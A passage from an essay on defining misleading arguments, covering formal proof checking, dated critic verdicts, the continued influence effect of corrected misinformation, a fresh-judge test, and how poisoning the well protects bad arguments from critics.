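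The same thing could happen with Kempe's paper if a model translated it into Lean today and silently substituted a modern proof. The check would succeed, but the double swap would remain in the paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem is false, so if the Lean statement were faithful, no proof of it could pass. Voevodsky might also have accepted in 1998 that the mistake was his own if Simpson's counterexample had been formally checked. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and Liu reports that another proof checker, Isabelle, confirmed it within a day.

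Lean does not check whether a proof credits earlier work or is easy to follow. All ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had Lean certificates, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. Unnecessary intermediate claims also give readers more to check. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40 per cent of the proofs became smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in Lean's main library, much of it written by people.

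Formal checking wouldn't have helped expose the three frauds, because Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from a measurement but not whether anyone made the measurement.

### Putting a date on the definition

If no critic has exposed an argument, that shows only that the critics who have tried so far found nothing wrong. In a recent example from Liu, three of the best available critics, the AI systems Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu's group built OSVerify and selected the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

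Papers that have passed careful human review can change status in the same way. The AI audits, which nobody could have run a few years earlier, covered 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. In seven of them, the theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists may have taken them for granted.

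A finding that an argument is not misleading should therefore have this form:

By date t, critics with access A had spent effort E on the argument, and none had reversed the verdict.

The table of cases helps show what critics could have exposed, which may differ from what they did expose. Heawood refuted Kempe's proof using nothing that its first readers lacked, so a competent critic could have exposed it in 1879. In 1912, a researcher who had only a cast of the Piltdown jaw could not have found the stain, but a curator with the original teeth and a microscope could have found the file marks. The Piltdown argument was therefore misleading in 1912 if the definition assumes a critic with access to the bones, but it might not count as misleading if the critic had only casts.

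Since nobody can wait for every future critic, it is better to judge an argument by the best critics now available and to state the date, so that people know the result may change. Counting only the critics of the argument's own time would be fair to the people whom the Piltdown bones fooled, because it wouldn't blame them for lacking Oakley's fluorine test, but it would also ignore the evidence from that test when we judge the argument today.

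The effort put into checking a result also matters more than the number of years it has stood. Mathematicians read Voevodsky's paper in seminars for about six years, but one series of lectures, in which Deligne checked each step, did more to test it than all of those seminars.

The time an argument has gone unrefuted should not include time when critics couldn't see it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They released it about a month later, after criticism of the secrecy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critic's blog post, complains that outsiders could not challenge the claims until then. The lack of a published refutation during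 that month was therefore no evidence for the proof. Likewise, if a transit forecast has been public for five years but the city released the passenger counts behind it only yesterday, critics have had one day to check whether the counts are real.

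## When a correction does not undo the effect

A critic can expose a mistake in time and still not undo its effect. Suppose the adviser tells the official that a hospital with 5,000 staff will open beside the last station. A critic shows the official that the hospital has chosen another site. The official believes the critic and changes her verdict to "unsound". A month later, planners bring her a cheaper version of the line, and she asks for a longer platform at the last station to cope with the morning crowds. She still expects the crowds the hospital would have brought, even though she would say, if asked, that the hospital isn't coming.

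Psychologists call this the continued influence effect: a person accepts the correction of a false claim but goes on reasoning from the claim.

### The empty closet

Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) reports the best-known experiments, which used a story about a warehouse fire. Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes an experiment of the same design in detail.

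Sixty-four students read a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and could not turn back. An early message blamed a short circuit in a closet. In message 5, a police investigator reported that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders had been in that closet. Other messages mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. One group learned in message 6 that the closet had been empty, and another learned this in message 12. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

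After ten minutes on another task, the students answered ten questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 in the group with the late correction and 4.0 in the group with the immediate correction. Yet everyone in the late group and 91 per cent of the immediate group had recalled the correction, and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert excluded the students who had not recalled it.

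The immediate group's result is surprising because earlier researchers had thought that people draw conclusions from a claim before it is corrected, then fail to find and revise them all. Students in this group had almost no time to draw conclusions before the correction, so they were probably reasoning from the paint and gas after learning that there were none.

This experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a correction. A second conference paper, Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), includes one. Students who never saw a correction made an average of 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas, and those who saw one made 3.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group, which read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, made 1.13.

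Some of this influence may be reasonable. Oily smoke and explosions are odd in a warehouse full of stationery, and paint and gas would explain them. A reader who knows the closet was empty might still suspect there was paint elsewhere in the building.

### How large the effect is

Later studies suggest a much smaller average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation for two groups of equal size, and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

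Walter and Tukachinsky also report that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time passed before the correction. All three conditions would hold if an adviser the official trusts had mentioned the hospital at four meetings and the critic spoke only at the fifth.

Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 attempts at correction, measured how far corrections move people, which is a separate question from how much influence remains. The correlation between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less was 0.35. It was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up and 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation, so studies that use invented stories may make correction look easier than it is.

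Researchers disagree about whether corrections of science misinformation work at all. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report that Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Butler and colleagues dispute this null result. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several kinds of study, including work on debunking and on continued influence. The meaning of any such figure depends on whether the researchers compared corrected people with people who got no correction or with people who never heard the false claim.

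Recent experiments point in different directions:

- Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news reports. The first report gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire, and the second sometimes replaced it with another, such as lightning. On a scale from 0 to 1, students relied on the first cause at 0.70 without a correction and 0.55 with one.
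- *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John. One was an accusation, for example that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, which the researchers later retracted for some readers. The evidence that it still affected their impression of him was mixed.
- Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which AI-generated videos reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

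People may try harder to be fair to John than to a politician. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) suggests that holding a disproved accusation against someone can look prejudiced, but that the wish to avoid looking prejudiced may not protect politicians whom people already dislike.

### Three explanations

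A correction may fail because it removes an explanation without replacing it. If the closet was empty, the reader no longer knows why there were explosions, and the paint and gas are the only explanation they have been given. The responses of the group that read about the shop across the street support this. Four fifths of them remembered what the shop sold, but they seldom used that information, because paint across the street doesn't explain the fire.

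Another explanation is a failure of memory, which Ecker and colleagues divide into two versions. In one, people never properly connect the correction with the claim it corrects. In the other, they make the connection, but a later question reminds them only of the claim. The second version fits people who can recite the correction when asked about it but forget to apply it when asked about something else. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is larger when people have encountered the claim more often or are tested later.

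Other evidence on memory is less clear. If people fail to connect a claim with its correction because they cannot hold both in mind, better working memory should reduce the effect. Ecker and colleagues report one study that found this and another that did not, and Wong and colleagues found no reliable link between working memory and how much students relied on the corrected cause. Ecker and colleagues also count a larger effect in older people as evidence for the second version, but *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) describes earlier research on age as inconclusive.

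The third explanation is that people don't fully believe the correction. Ecker and colleagues conclude that the credibility of the correction's source matters, though perhaps less than the credibility of the misinformation's source, and that seeming trustworthy may matter more than seeming expert. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the misinformation, which also fits this explanation. Distrust explains the warehouse results less well, because the same police investigator sent both messages about the closet.

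If a correction fails because the person distrusts it, she may not be making a mistake. If the official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the critic is wrong about the hospital, she should still plan for an average of 1,500 extra staff. Researchers therefore need to ask how sure she is of the correction before they treat her longer platform as an error.

### Filling the gap

If the gap explanation is right, a correction should work better when it includes another cause. Johnson and Seifert tested this on 81 students. In one version of the story, firefighters also found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which suggested arson.

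| What people read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, with no paint or gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare correction had almost no effect. Adding a new cause removed about three quarters of the extra inferences, although only 75 per cent of that group recalled the correction, compared with 95 per cent of the group given the bare correction. People still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as before, but some of these mentions came from their written summaries of the story, where people can mention a claim without relying on it.

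Ecker and colleagues advise above all that a correction include an alternative explanation. They also recommend explaining why the claim is false, using a source people trust, and repeating the correction, because its benefit can fade within weeks. Restating the false claim while correcting it helps too. In the bushfire study, reminding students that officials had first suspected arson lowered their reliance on arson from 0.55 to 0.49, and the share of reports for which they recalled that the cause had changed rose from 32 to 53 per cent. Warning people in advance that misinformation tends to persist is not enough to prevent the effect, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

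This advice favours a critic who has a replacement story, true or not. An honest critic may know only that the hospital isn't coming, while a dishonest one can add that the adviser's brother owns the land beside the station, which would explain why she mentioned a hospital. A critic facing an obfuscated argument is in the weakest position, since she can't even say which step is wrong.

### The backfire effect

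The continued influence effect is easy to confuse with the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more. With the warehouse story, students who read no correction averaged 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas, those who read one averaged 3.40, and those who had read only about the shop averaged 1.13. The corrected group shows continued influence because its average is well above 1.13. It would show a backfire effect only if its average were above 3.88.

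Ecker and colleagues review three proposed kinds of backfire and find little support for any of them:

| Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too many counterarguments | The only study found that more counterarguments worked better, as long as they were relevant |
| Repeating the false claim makes it familiar | Early findings did not replicate or remain unpublished, and reminders of the claim improve corrections |
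| The correction threatens the person's identity | Early demonstrations proved hard to replicate, partly because of unreliable measures, though occasional findings still appear |

*Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) likewise notes that attempts to replicate the familiarity effect have failed. The critic can therefore name the hospital when she corrects the claim about it, and can raise more than one objection without fear of strengthening the adviser's case.

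### Jurors told to disregard evidence

When a witness mentions something inadmissible, the court may tell the jurors to disregard it, and it depends on them being able to do so. Johnson and Seifert cite a 1983 experiment by Carretta and Moreland on such instructions as an early case of the same pattern. People remembered the instruction when asked, but the evidence still influenced their judgments when compared with those of people who had never heard it. One experiment doesn't show how often this changes the outcome of a trial.

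Jurors also differ from the readers of the warehouse story in that the evidence they are told to ignore can be true. A court may exclude evidence because of how the police obtained it. A juror who still uses it has disobeyed the court, but she may have a more accurate view of what happened. Comparing her with jurors who never heard the evidence shows whether it influenced her, but not whether it misled her.

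### What a verdict leaves out

These findings create two problems for a definition based on verdicts. The first arises when the verdict changes. The official called the plan unsound after the critic spoke, so the adviser's talk correctly counts as misleading. But anyone who looked only at her verdict would also conclude that the critic had undone the damage, and the request for a longer platform shows otherwise.

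The warehouse experiments contain a similar contrast. Across all three groups in the study with the shop, 64.5 per cent of students referred to the paint and gas at least once as if they had been there, but only 13.1 per cent blamed them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. The two answers could both be right, since a short circuit could have started a fire that paint then fed. But a researcher who asked only about responsibility would have missed most of the influence. The test on reasons, in which the judge decides separately whether a claim supports the plan, might also miss it. The official would say that the hospital gives no support to the plan, because she knows it isn't coming. To detect the influence, we have to ask questions that don't mention the hospital but whose answers could depend on it, such as how long the platform should be.

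The second problem is worse. If the official has thought about the hospital for so long that no reply changes her verdict, the talk passes the test, just as it would with a judge who ignores all criticism. Planting an obvious error in the plan would expose such a judge, but it would not reveal the problem here, because the official may be open to criticism of everything except what the adviser has taught her to expect.

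### The fresh-judge test

The fresh-judge test asks what the official would have concluded if she had met the argument and the criticism together, with no earlier exposure to either. If F is that verdict, then

x is misleading if J(x) ≠ F.

F is the final verdict V, except that the judge must not have heard the adviser alone before the debate. If such a judge would say "unsound", the adviser's talk misled the official, even if nobody can change her mind now.

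However, the students who read the correction in the next message drew as many conclusions from the paint and gas as those who read it late. So a fresh judge may also keep reasoning from the false claim. To measure that influence, researchers need another group that never hears the claim. The table shows invented results for four randomly assigned groups of similar officials.

| What the officials hear | Call the plan sound | Want the longer platform |
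|---|---|---|
| The talk alone | 80% | 75% |
| The talk, then the full exchange a week later | 70% | 65% |
| The talk and the full exchange together | 35% | 50% |
| The same exchange with no mention of the hospital | 30% | 20% |

The talk misled officials of this kind, because 80 per cent accepted the plan after the talk alone but only 35 per cent did when they heard everything together. Hearing the adviser a week early accounts for the difference between 70 and 35 per cent. Among those who heard everything together, the false claim about the hospital raised acceptance only from 30 to 35 per cent, but it more than doubled the share who wanted the longer platform.

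Without the last group, we could not interpret the 50 per cent. The bushfire study has this limitation. Students who read both the correction and the reminder still scored 0.49, but people who had never read about arson might also have agreed somewhat that the government should spend more on preventing it.

### Estimating a person who does not exist

The fresh-judge test is hard to apply because it depends on how the official would judge if she had never heard the talk. Researchers have to estimate F from other people, and a comparison between groups can't show whether the talk misled her in particular.

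Suppose she is one of the 80 in 100 who said "sound" after the talk alone. Of every 100 people who hear everything together, 35 say "sound". If all of those 35 would also have accepted the plan after the talk alone, 45 of the 80 would have reached a different verdict as fresh judges. If instead the 20 who rejected the plan after the talk would all have accepted it after the full exchange, only 15 of the 80 would have said "sound" either way, and 65 would have changed. The chance that the talk misled her is therefore between 56 and 81 per cent, and larger groups would not narrow the range.

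Detecting small effects also requires very large groups. A study would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the average size in Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis. The studies they combined averaged about 200 participants.

Researchers must also decide what to leave out of the version without the false claim. This is easy when the claim is about a closet or a hospital, but much harder when a talk misleads through its framing, because there may be no sentence to remove.

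If the judge is a language model, researchers can get a fresh judge more easily, by starting a new conversation in which the model has not heard the adviser. A fresh human judge may be impossible to find if, for example, the adviser has made her case on television every night for a month and everyone in the city has heard about the hospital.

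## Deceivers who discredit the critic in advance

An adviser can also protect a bad argument by discrediting its critic in advance, a tactic known as poisoning the well. Suppose she ends her talk by telling the official that the critic works for the bus company and objects to every rail plan. The next day the critic says that page 143 of the plan counts the same commuters twice. The critic is right and has never worked for the bus company, but the official was expecting an objection and doesn't open the plan to check.

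### Newman and Kingsley

The phrase comes from a quarrel between two English clergymen. At Christmas 1863, according to *The Writing of the 'Apologia'*, Charles Kingsley wrote in *Macmillan's Magazine* that truth for its own sake "had never been a virtue with the Roman clergy", and claimed that John Henry Newman, a convert to Catholicism, taught this. Newman protested, and Kingsley answered with a pamphlet. Near its end, Kingsley wrote that he would now doubt every word Newman might write, since Catholic moralists permitted equivocation and any denial might be equivocal.

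In *Mr. Kingsley's Method of Disputation* (1864), Newman called discrediting a critic in advance "poisoning the wells". Fallacy Files' *Poisoning the Well* traces the image to the medieval myth that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning town wells, which people used as an excuse to persecute them.

Newman complained that a better defence would now do him more harm. Kingsley could call him a clever logician if he was convincing, an actor if he was angry, and a smooth hypocrite if he was calm. He compared himself to a sane man locked in an asylum by mistake, who pleads his case to visitors and hears them remark how naturally he talks. But he expected the attack to fail, because the public had known him for years and many people could vouch for him.

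*Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) analyses the tactic as a way to silence an opponent, which violates her right to argue about an issue both sides have agreed to discuss. Nobody stopped Newman from publishing, though. He stood to lose any chance of changing a reader's mind, which is the loss that matters for a definition based on verdicts.

### Predicting the objection

A speaker can weaken an objection just by predicting it. In 2015 the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines and the high cost of doing business. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) describes the general pattern, in which a speaker makes a claim, warns that the hearer will meet contrary evidence, and suggests that it is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it.

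Begby argues that it can be reasonable for the official to accept this. If she has good reason to trust the adviser's conclusion about the plan, she also has good reason to trust the adviser's assessment of the evidence, including evidence she hasn't heard yet. Begby thinks that manipulators can exploit this trust and that honest experts can use it to guide people through evidence too complicated for them to weigh alone.

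Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that predicting disagreement is itself evidence against the speaker. If a stranger tells us it is 2 pm and warns that others may say 4 pm, we should trust her less than if she had just said 2 pm. When somebody later says 4 pm, we may not change our minds much, but only because we have already taken the disagreement into account. In Butzer's view, the tactic works when the hearer already has reason to trust the speaker more than the critics. We can reasonably trust a professor of constitutional law over the patrons of a bar, but we shouldn't dismiss an equally eminent colleague's opinion just because she predicted it.

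Butzer deals only with speakers who mention the objection and move on. Begby also describes speakers who discredit the source of the objection, as the adviser did with the critic.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose the official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the adviser's argument is flawed. A reliable critic objects to flawed arguments and only to those, while an unreliable critic objects to everything. If r is the official's trust, meaning the probability she gives to the critic being reliable, then an objection raises the chance of a flaw to

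0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7(1 − r)]

The objection also affects her trust, because an unreliable critic was more likely to object.

| Trust before the objection | Chance of a flaw after it | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 55% |
| 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% | 23% |
| 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% |

If the official changes her verdict when a flaw becomes more likely than not, the critic's objection will change it only if she trusts the critic at about 57 per cent or more. At 80 per cent trust the objection reverses her verdict, but if the adviser has cut her trust to 20 per cent, the same objection barely affects her verdict.

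With these numbers, it would also be a mistake for the adviser to predict the critic's objection without discrediting the critic. If the official's trust in the critic is 80 per cent and the adviser convinces her that the critic will object, she should raise her estimate of the chance of a flaw to 68 per cent before the critic has said a word. The adviser has to damage the critic's reputation enough to outweigh this increase.

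After the objection, the official's trust in the critic falls from 20 to 7 per cent. If the critic then objects to another plan that also has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, the objection raises that chance only to 32 per cent. So an honest critic who keeps finding real mistakes looks less and less reliable unless somebody checks the objections.

The adviser's correct prediction may also lead the official to trust her more, though it shouldn't here. An adviser who knows what is wrong with page 143 has at least as much reason to expect an objection as an honest adviser facing a critic who objects to everything.

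### Echo chambers

Whole communities can learn this kind of distrust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that trusts its members far more than outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for this difference in trust. He contrasts it with an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear from outsiders. Outside evidence can break up a bubble, but it may make people in an echo chamber surer of their beliefs, because their leaders told them to expect such evidence.

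His example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that leading American Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum devoted to the theory, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members of the forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

Nguyen also points out that conspiracy theories make independent critics look like a single source. In the calculation above, suppose ten critics object to the plan and the official gives each only a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. If she thinks their reliability is independent, the chance that all ten are unreliable is about 11 per cent, so the chance of a flaw rises to 80 per cent. Four such critics would be just enough to reverse her verdict. But if she believes that the bus company controls all of them, any number of objections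 count as only one, and the chance of a flaw stays at 35 per cent.

People in an echo chamber may be reasoning well from what they have learned. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in one who seeks out new sources and carefully checks each against what she already believes. Her diligence makes her more confident in the views she grew up with, because she uses those views to decide which sources to reject.

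### Experiments on discrediting a source

*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on a source that came straight after the claim. In the first experiment, 292 people read invented news reports, including one in which a researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. Some versions said the claim was false, some said the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, and some said both. Revealing the conflict of interest reduced people's reliance on the claim, though by less than a correction did, and the two together reduced it most.

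The kind of attack seems to matter. The same paper describes an earlier study by Barnes and colleagues in which attacks on a scientist's honesty reduced belief in misleading claims as much as direct challenges to the claims did, while attacks on the scientist's competence had no effect. Other studies the paper reviews, including one about opponents of vaccination, found no benefit from discrediting sources. If the first result is right, calling the critic corrupt served the adviser better than calling the critic careless would have.

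In one experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. People who were warned just before the video that it was probably fake thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video. British viewers found the witness more credible when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, possibly because the artificial British voice was easier to recognise as fake. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to make her less credible.

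The two experiments tested these warnings and attacks only against false claims. A deceiver would use them against true ones, for example by calling a genuine video a deepfake. The results still suggest that discrediting a source usually weakens its influence without removing it.

### Inoculation

Psychologists use advance warnings to protect people from misinformation, and call this inoculation. William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He tested it on beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal. People who first read weak arguments against a belief, along with refutations, resisted a later attack on it better than people who had read only arguments in its favour.

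In a 2017 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a misleading petition against the consensus erased almost all of that gain. A general warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided preserved about a third of the gain. Adding specific facts about the petition, such as that some signatures were fake, preserved about two thirds.

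The general warning, like the adviser's attack on the critic, is a claim that somebody with a bad motive will disagree. It could be used equally well against honest scientists. The specific facts are harder to misuse because people can check them. Similarly, an honest adviser might tell the official that the critic will complain about page 143 and that the note on page 141 answers her. The official can then read both pages.

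We can also compare how people respond to good and bad objections after a warning. The invented figures below are for officials who hear both real and made-up objections.

| Warning | Real objections accepted | Made-up objections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% |
| Explains how to check an objection | 65% | 15% |
| Says that critics are corrupt | 20% | 12% |

Both warnings protect officials from made-up objections, but only the first makes them better at telling made-up objections from genuine ones. The second warning would score slightly higher in a study that included only made-up objections.

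Real inoculation does fairly well on this measure. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), a meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised the credibility of real information by 0.20. It did not reliably reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

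Other results are less encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), an accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but no better at judging true ones or false statements that supported action. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that some inoculations may make people slightly more suspicious of ambiguous but real news, though the design of the studies may explain some of the general scepticism they report.

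### Why the attack passes the test

If the attack on the critic leads the official to dismiss every objection, the adviser's talk passes both the one-reply test and the final-verdict test, just as it would with a judge who had always been stubborn. Without the attack, the same talk would have failed both tests at page 143. Under this definition, therefore, the more thoroughly the adviser discredits her critics, the safer her argument is from being classed as misleading.

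The critic's one remedy is to begin her reply by defending herself, for instance by opening her accounts to show that the bus company has never paid her. If this restores enough trust, her point about page 143 will reverse the verdict, and the talk will count as misleading after all. An attack like Kingsley's is designed to prevent this by making a good defence look like further evidence of cunning.

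### Four possible repairs

The city could let the critic speak first. This would make no difference to an official who reasons as in the calculation. The objection would raise the chance of a flaw to 68 per cent, and the attack on the critic would then lower it to 35. Real people may do better with this order, since the official might open page 143 before anyone has given her a reason not to. But the critic would need to reach her before the adviser did, and Nguyen's teenager had already heard the attack on outsiders in childhood.

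A critic can protect her objection from a personal attack by hiding her identity. If the official receives an unsigned note about page 143 and trusts unsigned notes at 80 per cent, the objection carries as much weight as it did before the adviser spoke. Anonymity doesn't help if the adviser has said that anybody who objects must be paid by the bus company, because the official will then take the objection as a sign that its author is corrupt. A critic also can't stay anonymous if her objection depends on her word, such as a claim to have counted the passengers herself.

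The fresh-judge test removes the effect of having heard the adviser first, but a fresh judge who hears the talk, the attack and the objection together may still believe the attack. To measure the attack's effect, researchers would have to leave it out for one group of officials. In the calculation, a judge who hears the attack ends up at 35 per cent and one who doesn't ends up at 68 per cent. But this procedure would leave out true warnings as well as false ones.

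The most promising fix is to treat the attack as a separate argument. The adviser claimed that the critic objects to every rail plan, so someone should argue against that claim, and the official should judge it separately from the plan. If a capable opponent can reverse that judgment, the attack was misleading, and the official should reconsider the plan without the attack. Because the official no longer accepts the critic's word, the opponent needs evidence that doesn't depend on it.

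A record of past reviews could raise the official's trust in the critic. Suppose unreliable critics object to 90 per cent of sound plans, and the city shows that this critic approved a rail plan the official knows to be sound. Her confidence that the critic is reliable rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The objection about page 143 then raises the chance of a flaw to 62.5 per cent, which reverses her verdict.

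The adviser might have prepared for this too, by saying that the critic sometimes approves a harmless plan to look fair. If the official believes that, she can learn much less from the critic's record. To protect herself, the official could ask the adviser, before the critic speaks, what the critic could do to prove honest. If the adviser can't name anything, no evidence could correct the accusation, and the official should give it little weight.

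Nguyen doubts that evidence alone can repair this kind of distrust, because people have to trust whoever presents the evidence. He gives the example of Derek Black, whose father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black later gave up all of his neo-Nazi beliefs and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. The official, who has to decide about the plan within days, doesn't have that much time.

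### When the warning is true

Now suppose the adviser is honest, the plan is sound, and the critic really works for the bus company and objects to every rail plan. The adviser's warning cuts the official's trust in the critic to 20 per cent, the critic invents a flaw, and the official keeps her verdict. Every number is the same as in the dishonest case, but here the warning has saved her from a mistake.

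A ban on advance attacks would therefore be too strict. *Poisoning the Well and Epistemic Privilege* uses a debate about affirmative action on a South African campus to raise a similar problem for Walton's analysis. A speaker's background can be relevant to what they are in a position to know, so an account of the fallacy has to explain when mentioning that background is legitimate.

A warning about one critic is different from a warning about all critics. The definition depends on what a competent critic could expose, so an argument can still be misleading after a bad critic has been discredited. If the bus company's critic is corrupt but page 143 does count the commuters twice, an independent engineer could still point this out and reverse the verdict. The adviser's talk would then be misleading even though her warning was true. The official should give the critic's word no weight but still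 read page 143, because she can check the objection without trusting the person who made it.

A warning about all critics leaves no critic the audience would trust, and sometimes even that warning is true. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise, who would have been right to believe that most people around him were untrustworthy and wanted to undermine his true beliefs. *From belief polarization to echo chambers* argues more generally that where deception is systematic, building an echo chamber might be a person's best defence.

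The anti-Nazi and the cult member may respond to every objection in the same way, so we can't tell them apart just by testing whether their verdicts change. The separate debate about the critics could distinguish them if the judge will listen to somebody who knows how the critics behave. If the judge trusts nobody outside the group, that debate can't begin, and the fact that no objection changes the verdict isn't evidence for or against the argument that led to it.
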